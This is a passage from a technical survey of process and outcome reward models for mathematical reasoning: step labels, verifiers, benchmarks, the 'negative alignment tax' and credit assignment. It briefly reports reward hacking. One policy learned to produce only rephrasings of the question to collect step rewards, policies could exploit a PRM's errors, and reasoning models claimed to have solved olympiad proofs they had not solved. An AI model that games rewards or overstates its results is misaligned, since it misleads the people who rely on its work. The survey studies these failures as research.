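Rollouts require a known answer, which a mathematical proof does not have. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) instead used Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A language model writes each step of a proof in ordinary mathematical prose and again in Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version passes the check. If a step fails, a second model decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the Lean code. The researchers kept correct proofs and those whose first failure the second model classed as mathematical, which gave them 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs. They trained the PRM only on the prose.

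The label's accuracy depends on that second model's decision. Another model reviewed 30 rejected steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error and classified 13 in each as sound. The researchers attribute most of these cases to faulty Lean code for correct steps. Some correct steps in proofs therefore receive negative labels, even though the checker itself is exact.

### Training a model to score steps

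The most common kind of PRM is a classifier, made by training an ordinary language model to output the probability that a step is correct. Lightman and colleagues had the model predict a single token after each step, while Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's final layer with one that outputs a number. Both versions can score a whole solution in a single pass.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

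loss = −Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *r*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *r*ᵢ)],

where *y*ᵢ is the label of step *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the model's score for it. Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to the first step of the mask solution, which is correct, and 0.8 to the second, which is not. The loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.2 ≈ 0.105 + 1.609 ≈ 1.71. Almost all of it comes from the bad step, so training will mainly lower that step's score.

Gadetsky and colleagues write the same objective as the probability of correctly locating the first error. In this example, the PRM assigns a probability of 0.9 to the first step being correct and 0.2 to the second being incorrect. It therefore assigns the error's true position a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and −log 0.18 is again about 1.71.

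An ORM can have the same structure. The ORM that Uesato and colleagues trained also made a prediction after every step, but every step in a solution got the same label, based on the final answer. Every line of the mask solution would count as correct and every line of the bird solution as incorrect.

### Models that write a critique first

Generative PRMs write an analysis before they judge a step, which a classifier cannot do. Researchers introduced several in 2025, including GenPRM, ThinkPRM and StepWiser.

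The verifier that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained is a recent example. It reads a proof, reasons about it, labels every step, and gives an overall verdict. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for accurate labels. If the proof contains an error, the reward is

*r* = 0.7 × *R*_c × *R*_i + 0.3 × *V*,

where *R*_c is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, *R*_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, and *V* is 1 if the overall verdict is right. Take a six-step proof whose last two steps are wrong. A verifier that flags only the sixth step gets 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. If it flags every step, *R*_c is zero and it gets only 0.3 for the verdict.

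This reward depends on the labels and the verdict, not on whether the critique is sound. The verifier's own reasoning therefore receives only outcome supervision, even though the verifier supplies process supervision to other models. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a way to address this, in which another model grades each critique against an expert's assessment. Because a single check of a difficult proof may miss a flaw, the paper's final system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time.

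Writing a critique takes more computation than a single pass, but it can improve accuracy considerably. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) compares classifiers with a generative verifier at checking translations of problems into formal language. At best, a step-scoring classifier scored a randomly chosen good translation above a bad one 80% of the time, and the generative verifier did so 96% of the time.

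### Step rewards from outcome labels

Yuan and colleagues found a way to get step scores without step labels or rollouts. They call the result an implicit PRM. It needs two copies of a language model, a reference copy π_ref that stays fixed and a copy π_θ that changes during training. The score of a whole solution *y* is

*r*(*y*) = β log [π_θ(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)],

where β is a constant. Training raises this score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others, so it uses only outcome labels.

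A language model assigns a probability to each step given the ones before it, and the probability of the whole solution is the product of these. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which gives each step *y*ₜ its own reward:

*r*ₜ = β log [π_θ(*y*ₜ | *y*₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(*y*ₜ | *y*₍<ₜ₎)].

With β = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, a step that has become twice as likely gets a reward of 0.05 × log 2 ≈ 0.035, and one that has become half as likely gets −0.035. The step rewards add up to the score of the whole solution.

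Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after step *t* is a kind of average of the scores the finished solution could get if the reference model completed it:

*q*ₜ = β log E[exp(*r*(*y*)/β)].

This value is close to the ordinary average when β is large, as with a soft label, and approaches the highest possible score when β is small, as with a hard label. The step reward is the change in the value, so it measures how much the step improved the prospects of success.

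An implicit PRM therefore has the same limitation as rollout labels, though it takes far fewer resources to build. In best-of-*N* selection, it beat the researchers' own version of Math-Shepherd with less than 1/38 of the training data, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it further. It seems much weaker at detecting mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested two implicit PRMs from the EurusPRM series, and both scored about 31 on ProcessBench. On GSM8K, the two models marked errors in more than half of the correct solutions.

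### Combining step scores

To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine each solution's step scores into one number, and the rule they use can change which solution ranks higher. Suppose solution A has four steps that each score 0.9, and solution B has three steps that score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.7. Multiplying the scores ranks B higher (about 0.69 to 0.66), but taking the lowest score ranks A higher (0.9 to 0.7).

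| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.656 | 0.686 | B |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.7 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.9 | 0.882 | A |
| Last step | 0.9 | 0.7 | A |

If the step scores are treated as probabilities, their product estimates the chance that every step is correct. The product favours short solutions, because each extra step multiplies it by a number below one. The minimum is the score of the weakest step alone. The geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores, removes the penalty for length. Lightman and colleagues chose the product, but their results with the minimum differed by less than one percentage point.

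The right way to combine step scores depends on what they measure. If each score is the chance of reaching a correct answer, it already reflects all the earlier steps, so multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty more than once. Suppose a completer succeeds 50% of the time after the first step, 60% after the second and always after the third. The product is 0.3, even though the completer now always succeeds. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product and minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or a judging model.

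*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how stable the rules are. In each set of 32 solutions, the study replaced one solution with a copy of another that had a step deleted, then recorded whether the winner changed. Across seven scoring models and two sets of problems, the winner changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean in all 14 combinations, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. However, the effect was small for the Qwen PRM. On its original solutions to 500 MATH problems, the two rules picked different solutions 216 times but got almost the same number of answers right, 372 with the product and 369 with the geometric mean.

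Published comparisons do not always use a PRM's original rule for combining step scores. Luo and colleagues multiplied OmegaPRM's step scores, but *The Weakest Link Tells It All* takes the minimum when it tests the same method.

### Test results in 2026

PRMBench, the other widely used test, checks whether a model can recognise faults in simplicity, soundness and sensitivity, so a step can count as faulty without being false. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, PRMBench's creators used a language model to alter solutions and had people verify the results. The usual score, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting faulty steps and one for recognising correct ones. Because the solutions come from PRM800K, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves models trained on that dataset out of its PRMBench comparison.

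In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues published results for current models and for small verifiers they had trained. For PRMBench, they report how often a model finds the first error. In IMO-GradingBench, a model judges whether a proof at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad is fully correct, and random guessing would score 50.

| Verifier | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench, first error found | IMO-GradingBench |
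|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on LeanPRM | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |

General-purpose models given only instructions scored highest, but a four-billion-parameter model trained on human labels came within two points of them on ProcessBench. In the 2025 Qwen study, a larger classifier trained on PRM800K scored only 56.5. Much of the gap between the two trained models probably comes from the smaller one's newer base model and its reasoning before the verdict, because Qwen3-4B scored 74.3 before any training as a verifier.

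ProcessBench may no longer distinguish between the strongest models. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues measured a score of 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini, higher than any in the newer comparison, although the prompts and scoring procedures differed. Differences are much clearer in grading olympiad proofs, where the verifier trained on PRM800K was only slightly better than chance and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4.

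General models also lead in medicine. On *MedPRMBench* (2026), which tests clinical reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a PRMScore of 75.4%, while a released PRM built for medicine had 56.1%. The specialised model caught 83.8% of the faulty steps but also flagged many correct ones.

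## What the comparisons in mathematics found

Step labels cost far more than answer checks, so researchers have tested whether they lead to more correct answers, sounder reasoning or both. Uesato and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison on a natural-language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. They compared a process-trained model, which imitated human solutions, with an outcome-trained one, which started from five worked examples and then learned only from right answers. Imitation needs hundreds of tokens of human writing per problem, while the outcome method needs only the one to four tokens of the answer.

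Each model wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and its most common answer counted as its final answer. The process-trained model was wrong on 22.3% of problems and the outcome-trained model on 23.5%. Annotators then checked the reasoning on 200 problems that each model had answered correctly, and found mistakes in 11.4% of the process-trained model's solutions and 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's. The process-trained model therefore reached the right answer by sound reasoning on about 69% of problems (0.777 × 0.886), and the outcome-trained model on about 61%.

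The researchers also tried using reward models to choose among the 96 solutions, and to train the policy:

| Training of the policy | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Trace errors (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating people | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Right answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitating people | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
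| Imitating people | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Right answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitating people, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitating people, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The ranges are wide because the raters often disagreed. The low end counts only solutions that both raters faulted, and the high end counts those that at least one faulted. Raters gave the same verdict on a whole solution 87% of the time, but most solutions were sound, so two lenient raters would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.915 when annotators looked for the first mistake in the training solutions. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually comes from a clear mistake, while a flaw behind a right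 answer can be subtle. In one case, an annotator failed a solution because of a blank line that the researchers thought harmless.

The differences among the best systems in the table are therefore too small to rank them. The gap between the first two rows is more convincing because the outcome-trained model did worse under both the strict and lenient counts, though the ranges overlap.

### An outcome reward model that learned to check steps

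The ORM was trained on outcome labels, but its predictions matched them only 77% of the time, compared with 85% for the step labels. The bird problem helps explain how this could happen. The first line of the solution is true, but its outcome label is "incorrect" because of a mistake three lines later. To predict that label, the ORM would have to predict the later mistake, which is much harder than learning what a correct calculation looks like.

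The pattern also held on the last step, when the ORM could see the whole solution. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps is simpler for the ORM than working out the answer itself. Their other results fit this explanation. Using the ORM to choose solutions reduced trace errors from 11.4% to 4.4% among solutions with right answers. Training the policy on ORM scores instead of answer checks reduced them from 12.4% to 5.5%, without step labels.

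Sounder reasoning also made the reward model's confidence more useful. Letting the imitation-trained system decline the 30% of problems where its process reward model was least confident cut its error rate from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction, compared with threefold for the outcome-trained model.

The researchers warn against expecting the same result in other domains. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so training an ORM on final answers can teach it to detect wrong steps. If manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction, training an ORM on satisfaction would not teach it to treat manipulation as an error.

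### A test on harder problems

The following year, Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for process supervision, using models built on GPT-4 and the competition-style problems in MATH. For each of 500 test problems, a fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions and a reward model picked one. The PRM's choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. The ORM did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%, and estimates that this equals the gain from using about eight times as much training compute.

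However, the two reward models learned from different data. The ORM trained on 100 random solutions per problem. This set was about ten times larger than the PRM's and did not overlap with it. Most of the PRM's training solutions were convincing but reached wrong answers, so an ORM trained on them would have seen few positive examples. Adding random solutions to the PRM's set did not produce a better ORM.

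The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less compute. The large PRM replaced the human labellers. For each of up to 200 solutions per problem, it labelled the steps up to the first error and gave a single verdict on the whole solution. A third set of labels came from checking the final answers of the same solutions. The reward models trained on step labels were best at choosing solutions at every dataset size. Those trained on whole-solution verdicts came second, probably because the large PRM could reject a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

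This experiment separates two weaknesses of answer checking: it does not locate mistakes, and it accepts trace errors. Correcting either one improved the choice of solutions. Lightman and colleagues consider the whole-solution verdict the fairer outcome baseline, because MATH may make trace errors seem a bigger problem than they are in other domains. However, the labels came from a model, and a small PRM may be able to imitate another model's judgements more easily than people's.

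The 2.6-fold gain from choosing solutions carefully comes from the same simulation. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions selected for labelling, 80% were the ones with wrong answers that the PRM scored highest, and the rest were the highest-scoring of those left. The 2.6 figure compares the slopes of two fitted lines, and the largest dataset fell slightly below its line. Retraining the small PRM during selection made the results unstable, and the researchers could not find out why.

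They also tested the large reward models on 234 questions from exams released after the models' training data had been collected:

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

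The PRM led on every exam, so its advantage probably did not come from memorised problems. Some of the margins were small, however, and in physics it beat choosing the most common answer by two questions.

All of these results measure selection, since Lightman and colleagues trained no policy by reinforcement learning. A policy trained on a PRM's scores could learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five balls, each a different colour. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up the same with probability 2/6, because Bob draws from six balls, two of which are the colour Alice moved. The model's solution counted only one of those two and answered 1/6, and the PRM accepted it. A mistake like this makes one answer wrong in selection, but rewarding it in training would make the miscount more common.

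### Why the two studies differ

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to having about eighty times as many step labels as Uesato and colleagues. In the small-scale experiment, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which matches the earlier result. With more step labels, process supervision performed better.

The difficulty of the problems probably mattered too. On hard problems, most solutions contain an error somewhere, so a label marking another one as failed gives a reward model little information. On GSM8K, the ORM had already learned to approximate step labels, so the PRM had less to add.

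The two papers also differ on how much labeling the earlier study, by Uesato and colleagues, required. Lightman and colleagues write that process supervision matched outcome supervision with less data in that study, while Uesato and colleagues write that outcome supervision needed less label supervision. Uesato and colleagues' description fits the main comparison, where the outcome-trained model needed a label of a few tokens per problem and the process-trained model needed a full solution.

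### The "negative alignment tax"

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better. In its announcement, OpenAI qualified this conclusion with "at least in the math domain" and suggested that the result could encourage developers to adopt process supervision.

The experiments support a narrower claim, that step labels produced a better reward model for choosing solutions. The paper argued for a safety benefit but did not measure one. For the alignment tax to be negative in practice, the gain would also have to persist when developers use the scores to train a policy, and be large enough to justify the cost of the labels. The comparison left out that cost, although a program can check MATH answers for almost nothing.

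Uesato and colleagues had already trained policies on both kinds of reward model. Of the policies that started from the imitation-trained model, the one trained on ORM scores got 12.7% of answers wrong and the one trained on PRM scores got 12.9%. This suggests that process supervision reduces accuracy very little, if at all, though their PRM was trained on very little data.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) also challenged the idea that outcome supervision has a built-in disadvantage. It proved that, if the training data covers the relevant behaviour well enough, reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from process supervision, up to a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. The researchers infer that any gap seen in experiments probably comes from the algorithms. A polynomial factor can still be large. If it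 were the square of the number of steps, a ten-step problem could need 100 times as much data.

### Comparisons since 2025

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained ORMs and PRMs under the same conditions, as both classifiers and generative models. In mathematics, with human step labels, the PRM classifier beat the ORM classifier, as in Lightman's study. Across 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions, the two classifiers performed about equally. The generative ORM was the most reliable, and the generative PRM was not competitive.

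The step labels for those 14 subjects came from a language model, so part of the change may reflect worse labels. Lee and colleagues also blame long solutions, because a PRM's mistakes accumulate. Suppose a PRM approves each sound step 98% of the time, independently of the others. It will approve every step of a sound solution 82% of the time if the solution has ten steps, but only 36% of the time if it has fifty. A PRM that stops at the first mistake in a solution will also reject the solution even if a later step corrects the mistake.

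*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models both for selection and for training a policy. The paper's method estimates the chance that each step introduces an error or repairs an earlier one, and learns from step and outcome labels together. The baseline for training was GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each solution's reward with the average for a group of solutions to the same problem.

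| Source of the scores | Accuracy in selection | Accuracy after training a policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (one sample; policy before training) | 64.4% | 59.2% |
| Answer checks alone (GRPO) | not tested | 63.0% |
| PRM, a fifth of PRM800K | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| Reward model trained on outcome labels | 73.9% | 62.9% |
| Qwen's PRM | 74.1% | 63.3% |
| Gan and colleagues' method | 74.4% | 65.4% |

The ordinary PRM improved selection by almost five points, yet the policy trained with it was slightly worse than before training. Success in best-of-*N* selection is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will work well in training. This was also an easy test for step rewards, because the researchers used step scores only on problems where every sampled solution had failed. The outcome labels came from a different, carefully filtered dataset, so the table does not compare equal amounts of step and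 outcome data.

One of the six models that generated solutions for selection was a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A single sample from it was right 51.6% of the time, but the ordinary PRM's choice was right only 46.0% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. The choice of the reward model trained on outcome labels was right 62.4% of the time. The PRM may have failed here because modern reasoning models often correct earlier mistakes, while PRM800K's labels stop at the first mistake.

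*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, July 2026) reports results more favourable to step rewards. The researchers used GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length. The outcome reward depended only on the final answer. Three other runs mixed the two rewards.

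| Reward | Accuracy on the test set | Valid reasoning (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |

Process rewards gave the highest accuracy, ten points above outcome rewards, but also the least valid reasoning. According to the paper's abstract, process rewards gave higher step validity, but the paper's results contradict this. The process-trained model wrote much longer solutions and often contradicted itself. This seems to follow from rewarding each calculation separately, since a solution can contain many correct calculations and still make no sense as a whole. Adding a small reward for the answer appears to have helped, although 45 questions are too few to be sure.

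Each condition had only one training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The process reward also contained more information, because it drew on reference solutions that the outcome reward did not use. The result shows that detailed human solutions can help a very small model, but leaves open whether marking steps would help a large one.

*SARL* (2026) describes a reward for the structure of a model's reasoning that doesn't use correct answers or judge whether steps are true. Training with this reward under GRPO gave an average accuracy of 72.2% on four mathematics tests, compared with 71.7% for rewarding correct answers and 64.5% before training. If such different rewards produce nearly the same accuracy, a one-point lead for a PRM is weak evidence for the value of judging steps.

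The later experiments suggest that the alignment tax depends on the quality of the step labels and how developers use them. A negative tax is best supported in the setting Lightman and colleagues tested, which was selecting short mathematical solutions with human labels.

### Do models trained on results reason correctly?

Outcome rewards might still improve reasoning if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this idea into a theorem about GRPO. Let *p* be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound solution has the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. GRPO gives each solution an advantage, its reward minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation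 σ. In a large group, the average advantages are

- sound reasoning: (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ
- unsound reasoning: −*p*(α − β)/σ.

If sound solutions are right more often than unsound ones (α > β), their average advantage is positive and that of unsound solutions is negative, so training on answers makes sound reasoning more common on average. Suppose 40% of solutions are sound, and that sound solutions are right 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%. The average reward is then 0.54 and its standard deviation σ is about 0.50, so the average advantage is about 0.72 for sound solutions and −0.48 for unsound ones.

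The theorem is about averages, and an unsound solution that reaches the right answer still has an advantage of (1 − 0.54)/0.50, or about 0.92, the same as a sound one. Training therefore reinforces errors in individual traces even when it favours sound reasoning overall. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not always exceed β, in which case training could reinforce bad reasoning overall.

To test the prediction, the researchers modified a common measure called Pass@*K*, the probability that at least one of *K* sampled solutions has the right answer. Their version, CoT-Pass@*K*, counts a solution only if its reasoning is also correct. If two of four solutions have the right answer but only one of those two has correct reasoning, Pass@2 is 5/6 and CoT-Pass@2 is 1/2.

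One study compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Under ordinary Pass@*K*, the original model caught up as *K*, the number of attempts, grew, and sometimes did better. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead for every *K* up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition with numerical answers. Its lead was less apparent on two easier tests, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

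The researchers then repeated this kind of training and tracked how the reasoning changed. The share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose from the start, but slowly. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still had flawed reasoning. Answers also improved faster than reasoning on harder questions.

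An eight-billion-parameter model judged the solutions, so these measurements are less certain than expert labels, despite several checks of each solution and some manual review. The measurements differ from the finding in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* that individual steps got worse under outcome training. The two studies used different models and different standards for good reasoning, and Wen's theorem allows for both results, depending on whether α exceeds β.

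Proofs are a harder test because a correct final answer earns little credit without the argument for it. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave eleven reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experienced judges graded each problem's solutions out of seven. The best score was 12.6 out of 42, from a May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, and seven models scored 2.0 or less. The scores were this low even though leading models were then matching top human competitors on contests with numerical answers. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

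Some of the mistakes looked like effects of training on answers. Models checked a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held, which often works when only the final number is graded. They also boxed final answers, as such training usually requires, on problems that had no single answer. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the condition in problem 5, but after further reasoning boxed only the number 2. But the study had no comparison group trained on steps, so it cannot show that outcome rewards caused the weak proofs.

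The low scores did not last. The original DeepSeek-R1 had scored 2.0, about a sixth of its update's score. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google's July 2025 announcement that an advanced version of Gemini had officially reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must also write full proofs.

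## How a reward for the result reaches the individual steps

When developers train a model on final answers, the only score comes after the last token, but training changes how likely the model is to write every step. The algorithm therefore needs a rule for how much of the final reward to assign to each step, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Better credit assignment lets a model learn more from the same set of graded answers.

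### The policy gradient

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, describe the usual setup. The state *s*ₜ is the problem plus the text written so far, and the action *a*ₜ is the next token. The reward is zero until the model stops writing, when a program checks the answer. Training then follows the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters θ raises the expected reward fastest:

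∇*J*(θ) = E[Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) × *A*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)].

The first factor inside the sum is the change that would make a token more likely. The second, the advantage *A*, sets the size and sign of that change, so tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm in several of the experiments above, uses only final results. According to *G3PO* (2026), many regard it as proximal policy optimisation's (PPO's) successor as the most widely adopted method. GRPO calculates a solution's advantage as its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation, as in the theorem of Wen and colleagues.

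Suppose the model writes four solutions to a problem and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a solution gets that solution's advantage, whether it is part of the decisive idea or just restates the question. If all four solutions are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

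### Value and advantage

The value of a state, *V*(*s*), is the expected final reward if the policy continues from there. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value is the chance of a right answer, which rollout labels also estimate. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it.

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and one of its attempts has three steps and a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the rewards across a large group of attempts would have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. GRPO would then give this attempt an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

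| | Chance of success afterwards | Advantage of the step | Value GRPO assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | | |
| Step 1 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −1 |
| Step 2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Step 3 | 0 | −0.1 | −1 |

The three advantages add up to −0.5, which is the result (0) minus the expectation at the start (0.5). Step 2 lowered the model's chances the most. The result-only signal wrongly penalizes step 1, which improved the model's chances, and it penalizes step 3 as heavily as step 2.

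These errors average out over many attempts. Of the solutions that begin with step 1, 60% succeed and receive +1, while 40% fail and receive −1. The average is +0.2, so training eventually makes step 1 more likely. But the individual signals vary so much that about 100 such solutions are needed before the average is two standard errors above zero. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason for the high variance of REINFORCE, an early algorithm that also gave every token the same signal. Most training methods for language models still do this, and the survey describes it as an open question whether methods with finer-grained signals would do better.

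### What reward shaping preserves

Developers could add rewards along the way so that the model doesn't have to wait for the final result. The danger is that the model will learn to collect those rewards instead of solving the problem. Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They assign each state a number Φ, called its potential, and add a reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* equal to

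*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ discounts later rewards and usually equals 1 for language models.

If the potential in the example is the chance of success, and is set to zero once the solution is finished, step 1 earns 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 and step 2 earns 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. Step 3 earns the final reward of 0 plus a change in potential of 0 − 0.1, which comes to −0.1. These are the advantages in the table. If the model had recovered at step 3 and answered correctly, that step would have earned 1 − 0.1 = +0.9, and the total would have been +0.5. Every solution's total is its result minus 0.5, so the ranking of solutions stays the same.

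The potentials in the middle cancel out, so this holds even when they are poor guesses. Shaping therefore doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change which policy the developers have when they run out of computing power, because good potentials can speed up learning and bad ones can slow it down. Shaping also leaves the faults of the original reward in place, so if a right answer reached through nonsense earned full marks before, it still does.

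The guarantee covers rewards for changes in potential, but not rewards for the potential itself. Suppose the potential is the model's chance of success, which stays at 90% while the model restates the question five times. The restatements earn nothing if each step's reward is the change in that chance, but 4.5 in total if the reward is the chance itself. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reported something similar in *Rewarding Progress*. When they rewarded steps with a strong model's success rates, the policy learned to produce only rephrasings of the question.

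Jia and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same if the reward for each step is its advantage under any fixed policy. The best policy can change if the reward is instead the value after the step, and they construct a case where this loses at least a third of the maximum reward. Many automatically labelled PRMs predict this kind of value, so developers should be wary of adding up these models' scores as rewards.

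### What the equivalence theorem assumes

In their main theorem, Jia and colleagues prove that, for a fixed dataset of solutions, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors. Each solution has a total reward but no step rewards. They look for a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the step rewards in each solution add up as closely as possible to its total. They then give these estimated step rewards to an algorithm designed for process supervision.

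This is surprising because a function could overrate one step by 0.3, underrate the next by 0.3, and still match the total. The proof relies on different solutions passing through the same state. If many beginnings and many endings meet at one state, an error in a particular beginning cannot cancel against all of the endings, so the error shows up in the totals.

With *n* solutions of *H* steps each, the error in the estimated performance of a policy is at most roughly

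*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(|*R*|/δ) / *n*),

where |*R*| is the number of reward functions under consideration, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and *C* measures coverage. *C* is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the dataset contains it. If the dataset never shows a step that the policy would take, *C* is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

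Suppose a task has ten steps with two options at each, and the dataset was made by choosing between them at random. Any particular sequence of choices appears about once in 1,024 solutions, but each option appears in about half of them. If the state at each step does not depend on earlier choices, *C* is at most 2. The theorem therefore improves on older bounds, which depended on the coverage of whole sequences and could grow exponentially with their length.

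Language models usually don't fit this favourable case. Their state includes all the text so far, so two solutions that differ in the first line can never reach the same state later. In the ten-step example, *C* would rise to 1,024. In discussing a related algorithm, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage measure essentially reduces to coverage of whole sequences at the token level.

Even with good coverage, the polynomial factor is large because the bound allows the number of solutions needed to grow with the cube of the number of steps. The theorem limits the number of examples needed, but not the computation needed to find a good policy. It also applies only to data collected in advance, whereas GRPO generates new solutions as the policy changes. The researchers leave that case to future work.

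The theorem also assumes that a solution's total reward is the sum of its true step rewards, so that both kinds of supervision describe the same goal and differ only in how much detail they give. The mask solution breaks this assumption if the step labels measure validity, because one of its lines is false but its result still earns full marks. The theorem therefore supports the claim that outcome training can find high-scoring solutions, but does not show that their steps will be sound.

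### Estimating the value of each step

PPO assigns credit by training a second network, called a critic, to predict the value of each state. GRPO leaves out the critic, which saves 112 gigabytes of memory when training a seven-billion-parameter model. GRPO performs well, although in theory the lack of a critic should make learning worse.

Kazemnejad and colleagues suspected that the critic had never worked properly. To check, they estimated the true value of each step from 256 rollouts. They then sampled five next steps from the same point and tested whether the critic scored the best one highest. For most of the training run, the critic did little better than chance, though the standard measure of a critic's quality had not detected a problem. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data while later ones are more varied.

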